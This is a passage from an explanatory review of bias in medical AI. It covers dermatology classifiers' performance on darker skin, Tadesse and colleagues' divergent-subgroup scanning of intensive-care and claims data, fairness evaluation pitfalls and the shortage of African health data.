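In the 2022 conference version, Kim and colleagues replaced the table with a graph of the results in each layer. The AUROC was fairly steady across layers for light and intermediate skin but varied for dark skin. They attribute this to the shortage of training images of dark skin, though the samples in the disease tests were small enough to make the results erratic anyway. The team made skin tone the main subject of a follow-up, *Evaluating the Impact of Skin Tone Representation on Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

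### Whether scarce data causes worse diagnosis

A network may process dark skin as unusual and still diagnose it correctly. In *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019) reported no measurable correlation between ITA and accuracy. They also found very little dark skin in the datasets, so the result mostly concerns light and medium tones. Cintas and Varshney worked on the paper, but Tadesse did not.

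In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) introduced a better test, the Diverse Dermatology Images collection. It has 656 photographs of lesions from Stanford clinics: 208 on skin types I and II, 241 on III and IV, and 207 on V and VI. A biopsy confirmed every diagnosis. The researchers tested how well three existing classifiers and a panel of three dermatologists could separate cancers from benign lesions using the photographs alone.

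Two of the classifiers missed a much larger share of cancers on dark skin. DeepDerm's sensitivity was 0.69 on types I and II but 0.23 on types V and VI, and ModelDerm's fell from 0.41 to 0.12. These figures exaggerate the difference in how well the programs detect cancer, because both classified fewer lesions on dark skin as malignant overall. On dark skin, DeepDerm flagged 23% of the cancers and 32% of the benign lesions, so it was useless for telling them apart. On light skin, it flagged 69% and 62%, which is hardly better. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on where a program's threshold is set.

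| | All diseases, types I–II | All diseases, types V–VI | Common diseases, types I–II | Common diseases, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across all diseases, every program and the dermatologists did worse on dark skin. But the two groups of patients also had different mixes of cancers. Daneshjou and colleagues tried to match each dark-skin lesion with a light-skin lesion of the same diagnosis, and used a similar diagnosis when they couldn't. As a result, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common types such as melanoma, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin.

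Excluding rare diseases eliminates the gap for ModelDerm and the dermatologists but narrows it only slightly for the other two programs. This fits the view that diverse data help, since ModelDerm's training images included Asian patients, while the other two programs were trained mostly on images of white patients. However, all of these comparisons are imprecise because the data include only 16 common cancers on dark skin.

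Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned the two programs whose internal settings they had, continuing the training on 60% of the new collection, just under 400 images. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. On the held-back images, DeepDerm now scored 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, and HAM 10000 scored 0.74 and 0.77. Three training methods meant to even out performance without new data had left DeepDerm's gap unchanged, which is not surprising because these methods balanced the sources of the images and not the skin tones.

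Fine-tuning on only a few hundred carefully labelled pictures closed the gap in this collection. It is less clear whether the improvement came from the dark skin in those pictures. They were also the programs' first examples of rare diseases and of the clinics' phone photographs, and HAM 10000 had previously been trained only on dermatoscope images. Fine-tuning on the light-skin images alone would help to separate these effects.

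### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) argue that unfamiliar diseases are a larger problem than skin tone. They compared a cancer classifier with three newer models: DermLIP and MONET, which learned from dermatology images and text, and DINOv3, which learned from everyday images. They left the networks unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the features each one extracts.

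The cancer model's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on familiar cancer images but 0.21 on a collection of mostly other conditions, such as eczema and infections, where random guessing among the seven categories would give 0.14. DermLIP did best on that collection, at 0.36. On the Stanford images, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the model. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest.

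Disease clearly matters a great deal in these results, but they are weak evidence about the effect of skin tone. The best group's score minus the worst group's can never be negative, so random variation always produces some gap. With 55 to 77 test images in each group, about a quarter of them cancers, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.1, and a real difference of similar size could easily go undetected. The disease and skin tone effects also come from different tasks, one with two possible answers and the other with seven, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

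Pooling studies helps compensate for their small samples. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, finds that the AUROC is 0.07 lower on darker skin. Differences in disease between the groups may account for part of this gap, because pooling doesn't remove them.

Three small pieces of evidence suggest that a shortage of training images does not fully explain why models perform worse on darker skin. In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, a model trained on cancers in skin types IV and V did worse than one trained on the same number of images of types I to III. In *Skin VAE*, a program that generates skin images reproduced light skin more accurately even after training on equal numbers of light and dark images. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin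 Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, found that models trained on a single skin-type group generally beat one trained on a balanced mixture. Developers may need more images of dark skin than of light skin to reach the same accuracy.

One reason may be that some lesions are harder to see against darker skin. In *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026), Paxton, Kapo and colleagues tested this on segmentation, the step in which a program outlines the lesion. They computed ITA for every pixel and measured how much the values inside the lesion differed from those of the surrounding skin. Because both sets of values come from the same picture, the difference is less sensitive to lighting than ITA alone.

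For three networks, the contrast between lesion and skin correlated at about 0.65 with the share of pixels the network classified correctly. Overall skin tone correlated below 0.2 with most measures of performance. Contrast had a smaller advantage on a stricter measure, the overlap between the network's outline of the lesion and the true one, where its correlation was 0.24 to 0.30.

Paxton and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on low-contrast lesions more than on skin-tone categories. That is sensible for the collections they used, which mostly show skin types I and II. But contrast depends partly on skin tone, since a brown lesion stands out less on brown skin. A program could fail more often on dark skin because the contrast is lower, and these collections include too few dark-skinned patients to show how often that happens.

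## Finding patient groups with unusual outcomes, and the gap in African data

The skin-tone tests compare groups that researchers chose in advance. Tadesse and his colleagues have also used a program to find a group by searching health records. The program looks for a divergent subgroup, which is the group of patients, defined by a combination of features, whose outcome rate differs most from the expected rate.

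### Why single comparisons miss groups

A model can look fair when each characteristic is checked separately and still fail people with a particular combination of two. *humancompatible.detect Toolkit for Bias Detection* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that accepts the same proportion of each age group and each race but rejects everyone who is both young and "blue".

Nobody can check every possible patient group by hand. If a hospital records 41 features with two values each, a group can include patients with the first value of each feature, the second, or either. That makes 3^41 possible groups, or about 36 billion billion. A search this large will also find groups that stand out by chance, just as a large neural network layer will have a few units with low p-values.

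In *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups*, Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2022) add that human analysts favour some hypotheses over others and tend to stop at the first "significant" pattern. Their program first ranks the features and keeps the most promising ones, then scans combinations of those for the most divergent group.

### Ranking the features and scanning for the group

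Take an invented hospital with 2,000 patients, of whom 200 (10%) die. Of the 200 patients admitted at night, 40 die.

| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted at night | a = 40 | b = 160 |
| Everyone else | c = 160 | d = 1,640 |

The program measures the link between night admission and death with Yule's Y, a version of the odds ratio that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc)) = (256.1 − 160) / (256.1 + 160) = 0.23

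It repeats this for every value of every feature, so a feature with five age bands gets five coefficients. The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, then turns them into one number for the feature. With the C coefficients sorted from lowest to highest,

G = 1 − 2 × Σ (Yᵢ / Σ|Y|) × (C − i + ½) / C

A feature is considered worth scanning if its values differ sharply in their link to the outcome, so features with a high G go through to the scan.

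This stage has a weakness that Tadesse and colleagues don't discuss. When a feature has only two values, its coefficients are always equal and opposite, here 0.23 and −0.23, and the formula gives G = 1.5 whatever their size. A condition that triples the risk of death therefore gets the same score as one that barely changes it. Using absolute values would only change the shared score to 0. Unless the team's code departs from the published formula, the order of the two-valued features is arbitrary. Ranking features one at a time also brings back the original problem, because age and race in the imaginary classifier would each show no association and might never reach the scan.

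The second stage gives each candidate group a score:

score = max over q of [log(q) · Σy − N · log(1 − μ + qμ)]

Here Σy is the number of deaths in the group, N is its size and μ is the average death rate. The unknown q is the factor by which the group's odds of death exceed the average odds, and the program picks the value that makes the score largest. For the night patients, the odds are 40/160 = 0.25, against 200/1,800 = 0.111 overall, so q = 2.25. Then

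score = 40 × log(2.25) − 200 × log(1.125) = 32.44 − 23.56 = 8.88

A group that died at the average rate would have q = 1 and a score of 0.

The program starts from a random group and improves it one feature at a time, finding the best set of values for that feature while keeping the others fixed. It needs to score only a few of the possible sets at each step because of the linear-time property also used in the scans of network activations. When changing any single feature no longer raises the score, the program stops and starts again from other random groups. Restarting can turn up a better group than the first run did, but it doesn't guarantee finding the highest-scoring one.

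For a given death rate, the score grows in proportion to the size of the group. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, but it works against the patients this research is concerned with. If only 20 people had been admitted at night and four had died, their mortality would still be double the average, but the score would be 0.89. Ten of the 20 would have to die before the group outscored the original 200. A population with few records can therefore be in serious danger without getting the top score, and the scan can't detect a population that has no records.

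### Telling a real group from a lucky one

If every patient had a 10% risk, the chance of 40 or more deaths in a group of 200 chosen beforehand would be about 1 in 60,000. That probability doesn't apply here because the program chose the group for its high death rate. A fair test compares the group with the most unusual group that the same search would find in data with no real pattern.

*Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (Mulang', Ogallo and colleagues, 2021), which Tadesse co-authored, makes this comparison with parametric bootstrapping. The program simulates a new outcome for each patient using the expected rate, runs the search again and records the best score, then repeats this many times. The p-value is the proportion of these runs whose best score is at least as high as the real one. Since each run includes a full search, the test accounts for the number of groups that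 the program could have picked.

*Sparsity-based Feature Selection for Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Tadesse, Wanjiru and colleagues, 2022), a companion to the 2022 method, uses a different test. It compares the group's score with the best scores from 100 random selections of the same number of features. A low p-value means that the features selected by ranking are better than chance would produce, but the group itself could still be a fluke because the test never reshuffles or simulates the outcomes. In the main paper, Tadesse and colleagues list every p-value as 0.0 without explaining how they calculated it.

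### Results in intensive care

Tadesse and colleagues tried the method on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. They selected 19,658 adults who stayed more than a day on their first admission to intensive care, leaving out surgical cases. They gave the program 41 features from the first 24 hours. The outcome was death within 28 days, and 17.2% of the patients died in that time.

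With all 41 features, the scan found 3,078 patients whose odds of death were 3.95 times those of everyone else. That works out to about 38% of the group dying, compared with 13% of the others. A difference that large in so many people is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the team measured it on the same patients the scan had searched, which tends to exaggerate the difference, and they didn't check the group on new patients.

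The main claim is that the scan needs fewer than half of the features. With the top 20 features (48.8%), it found a group of 3,183 patients with an odds ratio of 3.86. Tadesse and colleagues compare the two groups by Jaccard similarity, the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either. The results give a similarity of 0.93 for MIMIC-III and 0.95 for the other dataset, 185,000 American insurance claims. The introduction swaps these two figures, but the abstract also gives 0.95 for the claims.

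| Features kept (MIMIC-III) | Patients in group | Odds ratio | Overlap with full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,577 | 3.60 | 0.32 |
| 10 or 15 | 4,386 | 3.65 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 3,183 | 3.86 | 0.93 |
| 25 to 41 | 3,078 | 3.95 | 1.00 |

The overlap rises sharply between 15 and 20 features. A hospital that kept only 15 would get a largely different group, and it wouldn't know this without running the full search that the ranking is meant to avoid.

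Tadesse and colleagues also report that their ranking was 81 times faster than existing methods. That figure is an average over six methods, and the two slowest, at 777 and 653 seconds, account for most of it. The new method took 3.3 seconds and the fastest existing one 11.3, so it saves eight seconds over a sensible alternative. On the claims data, the new method took 71 seconds and the fastest existing one 114.

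Speed matters more in the scan itself, where the companion paper reports that using 20 features cut the time to less than a third. The results also give a reason not to make too much of any single group. In that paper's slightly smaller cohort, the scan gave almost the same score to a group of 3,078 patients (348.77) and a group of 4,218 (348.91), so a doctor would learn more from a list of the leading groups than from the top one alone.

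The 20-feature group consists of patients on certain hospital services, with certain types of insurance and levels of urine output, apparently on a ventilator on the first day, and with no record of psychosis, depression or drug abuse. An intensive-care doctor would expect much of this, since patients who need a ventilator are very ill. The scan finds where deaths are concentrated but does not explain why. Staff probably record depression less often when a patient is close to death, or patients with these diagnoses come in for less deadly reasons, and depression itself is unlikely to protect people.

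### Unusual outcomes and model errors

The MIMIC-III result concerns patients, and no diagnostic model was involved. To find where a model errs, the scan has to compare the outcomes with that model's predictions. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016), which predates the team's work, introduced this version. The average μ gives way to the model's predicted risk p for each patient:

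score = max over q of [log(q) · Σy − Σ log(1 − p + qp)]

The two versions can give opposite results. If a model had predicted a 20% risk for each of the night patients, its predictions would have added up to exactly 40 deaths. The second version's score would then be 0, because the model correctly predicted the group's higher risk. If 20 of another 200 patients died, which is the hospital's average rate, the first version, an ordinary scan of outcomes, would score them 0 and miss them. The second would score them 4.1 if the model had predicted a 5% risk for each.

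Both 2022 papers on feature selection use the average. So do Mulang' and colleagues, who studied 337,078 Americans newly diagnosed with knee osteoarthritis, about 4% of whom had a joint replaced. The scan identified a group with a higher rate of surgery: people aged 55 to 64 in the West, North Central and South regions with certain types of employment or retirement status. The higher rate might mean that these people get too many operations, that other patients get too few, or that surgeons prefer to operate at that age. A difference in outcomes is evidence of unfairness only if there is some standard for what the rate should be.

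Mulang' and colleagues then ask which features matter most to the result. Their program swaps a group's values for others, such as one age band for another, and looks for the smallest change that makes the group no longer unusual. This helps describe the group, but it doesn't show that changing a feature would change a patient's treatment.

*Beyond Protected Attributes* (2022), also co-authored by Tadesse, looks for deviations in both data and models, but its main example again concerns an outcome. Students with a high course load who did not come from the most prosperous tenth of UK regions were 2.3 times as likely to fail or withdraw, and coming from Ireland or Wales reduced this risk by 37%. Checking only gender and disability might have missed this pattern. This is a good reason to search widely, but none of these results shows that a clinical model fails a particular group.

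Two papers from 2025 complicate the search for such failures. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a program to sort chest X-rays and skin lesions into 15 groups by their appearance and a classifier's predictions. The classifier's accuracy was below 60% for some groups of X-rays, but about 90% for most. Comparisons by 20 recorded attributes, such as sex, age and other illnesses, found no group with accuracy that low. The low-accuracy groups did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, and the skin-lesion groups reflected the lesion's colour and size instead.

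The classifier was only 5% accurate on one of the skin groups, which had 721 benign lesions and 17 cancers. This is less alarming than it sounds because the program sorts partly by the classifier's predictions, so it can gather the lesions that the classifier called malignant. When cancer is rare, most of those will be benign. The result is still useful to anyone who wants fewer false alarms, but it may not reveal a hidden type of patient. The X-ray finding is the stronger reason to look beyond demographic labels.

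The other paper, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025), shows that even the best possible model will often fail the usual test of fairness, in which researchers compare a model's accuracy or sensitivity between groups. For example, suppose a model sorts patients into low risk, of whom 5% die, and high risk, of whom 40% die, and flags the high-risk patients. These death rates hold in each of two towns with 1,000 patients each.

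| | Low / high risk | Deaths | Deaths among flagged patients | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 900 / 100 | 85 | 40 | 47% |
| Town B | 500 / 500 | 225 | 200 | 89% |

The model gives patients with the same risk the same result wherever they live, but its sensitivity is almost twice as high in town B. To make sensitivity equal, its developers would have to treat people with equal risks differently. A better model wouldn't remove the gap, because it comes from a difference in health between the towns, which may be unjust.

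Pfohl and colleagues recommend that researchers who compare groups state what they think causes the differences and then control for it, for example by reweighting the patients so that the groups are comparable. Daneshjou and colleagues used this kind of control when they tried to match diagnoses across skin tones. The scan that uses predictions also avoids the problem in the table, because it tests whether the predicted risks are right in each group, and they are right in both towns.

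Neither approach helps if the data leave people out in a biased way. If patients from a poor district die before they reach the hospital, the records will make the district look healthier than it is. A model that is accurate on those records can then still be wrong about the district. Pfohl and colleagues show that the observed data can't reveal such an error without assumptions about how patients came to be included.

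### African patients in health data

African patients are among those most often left out of health data. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) compared the participants in genome-wide association studies, which search for genetic variants linked to disease, with the world's population. It also counted publications on electronic health records by the region studied.

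| | Share of research | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| African ancestry, genetic studies to April 2025 | 1.1% | 15.5% |
| European ancestry, genetic studies to April 2025 | 87.0% | 9.0% |
| Africa, health-record publications in 2024 | 2.5% | 18.6% |
| South Asia, health-record publications in 2024 | 1.8% | 24.2% |

People of African ancestry take part in genetic studies at about a fourteenth of the rate expected from their population. The European share of participants rose from 81% in 2016 to 86% in 2021, according to an earlier analysis that Wang and colleagues cite. These genetic figures describe ancestry, not residence, so they don't show how many participants live in Africa. The figures for health records count publications, each of which may cover ten patients or a million. Africa's figures are still low enough to clearly show a shortage, and South Asia's shortage is worse.

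Wang and colleagues attribute the gap in African data to late adoption of electronic records, weak research infrastructure, lack of funding and poor access to data. The shortage of dark skin in textbooks has different causes, and a publisher could fill a dermatology atlas with pictures of dark skin from American clinics without including any African patients. Tadesse's team tested the scan on American hospital records and insurance claims, although many of the researchers worked in Nairobi.

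Tadesse and three IBM colleagues worked directly with African data in *Prediction of neonatal mortality in Sub-Saharan African countries using data-level linkage* (Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues, 2020). They argue that the region's surveys are too small and scattered for machine learning, partly because different organisations collect them separately. They tried to predict newborn deaths, typically 2–4% of the records, from a survey in Ethiopia by the programme Performance Monitoring for Action (PMA). To improve the predictions, they added data from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) of Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria.

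The surveys had different questions and respondents, so the team couldn't just append one to the other. They compressed each survey to the same number of columns and measured the distance between every pair of records. For each record in the Ethiopian PMA survey, they took the median answers of the nearest records in the other survey and added these as extra columns. The best results came from compressing the data with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reduce records to a few numbers and reconstruct them.

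| DHS survey linked to the Ethiopian PMA data | AUROC, random linking | AUROC, autoencoder linking |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 0.606 | 0.900 |
| Burkina Faso | 0.633 | 0.900 |
| Ghana | 0.645 | 0.941 |
| Kenya | 0.494 | 0.846 |
| Nigeria | 0.549 | 0.861 |

Without linking, the AUROC was 0.459, slightly worse than guessing. There are reasons to doubt that linking raised it to 0.941. The extra columns describe people in another survey, chosen only because their records resemble the original one, so they contain no new facts about the Ethiopian family. They might help a model use the existing facts better, but with the other two ways of compressing the data, the AUROC reached at most 0.693. Even random linking raised the AUROC in every case, which suggests that the results vary a lot by chance.

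In their two-page paper, Tadesse and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and they don't describe how they separated training from test records. If the columns used for matching included information about the deaths, the program could have obtained the answer directly from them. The paper doesn't rule this out, so the analysis behind the high figures needs to be repeated with training and test records kept separate from the start.

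The study also does not show that a model built in one country works in another. The team always predicted deaths in the Ethiopian PMA survey and never trained a model in one country and tested it unchanged in another. That test would matter to a health ministry with little data of its own.

Even with more African records, researchers would still have to decide which groups to compare. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI and found that 90% grouped patients by demographic variables, mainly sex and race or ethnicity. Only two studies compared hospital locations, such as rich and poor countries. Citing earlier work, they note that language and the urban-rural divide may matter in Africa but are missing from American frameworks.

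Mahamadou and colleagues offer no African data to support this, but the point is hard to dispute. American racial categories would put nearly all of a Nairobi hospital's patients in one group, so a comparison by race could show no disparity even if people from remote villages got much worse care. Their evidence comes from Stanford, where 28 interviews and focus groups about three AI tools identified 11 groups at risk, most of them defined by social circumstances or illness. Researchers could ask patients and staff in Nairobi or Addis Ababa the same questions.

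One advantage of the subgroup scan here is that nobody has to decide beforehand which characteristics deserve protection. But it can search only recorded data. The DHS surveys record whether a household is urban or rural, so a scan could find a group of rural families with unusually many newborn deaths. If a hospital database doesn't record language, a scan couldn't show that patients fare worse when they don't share a language with their doctor.
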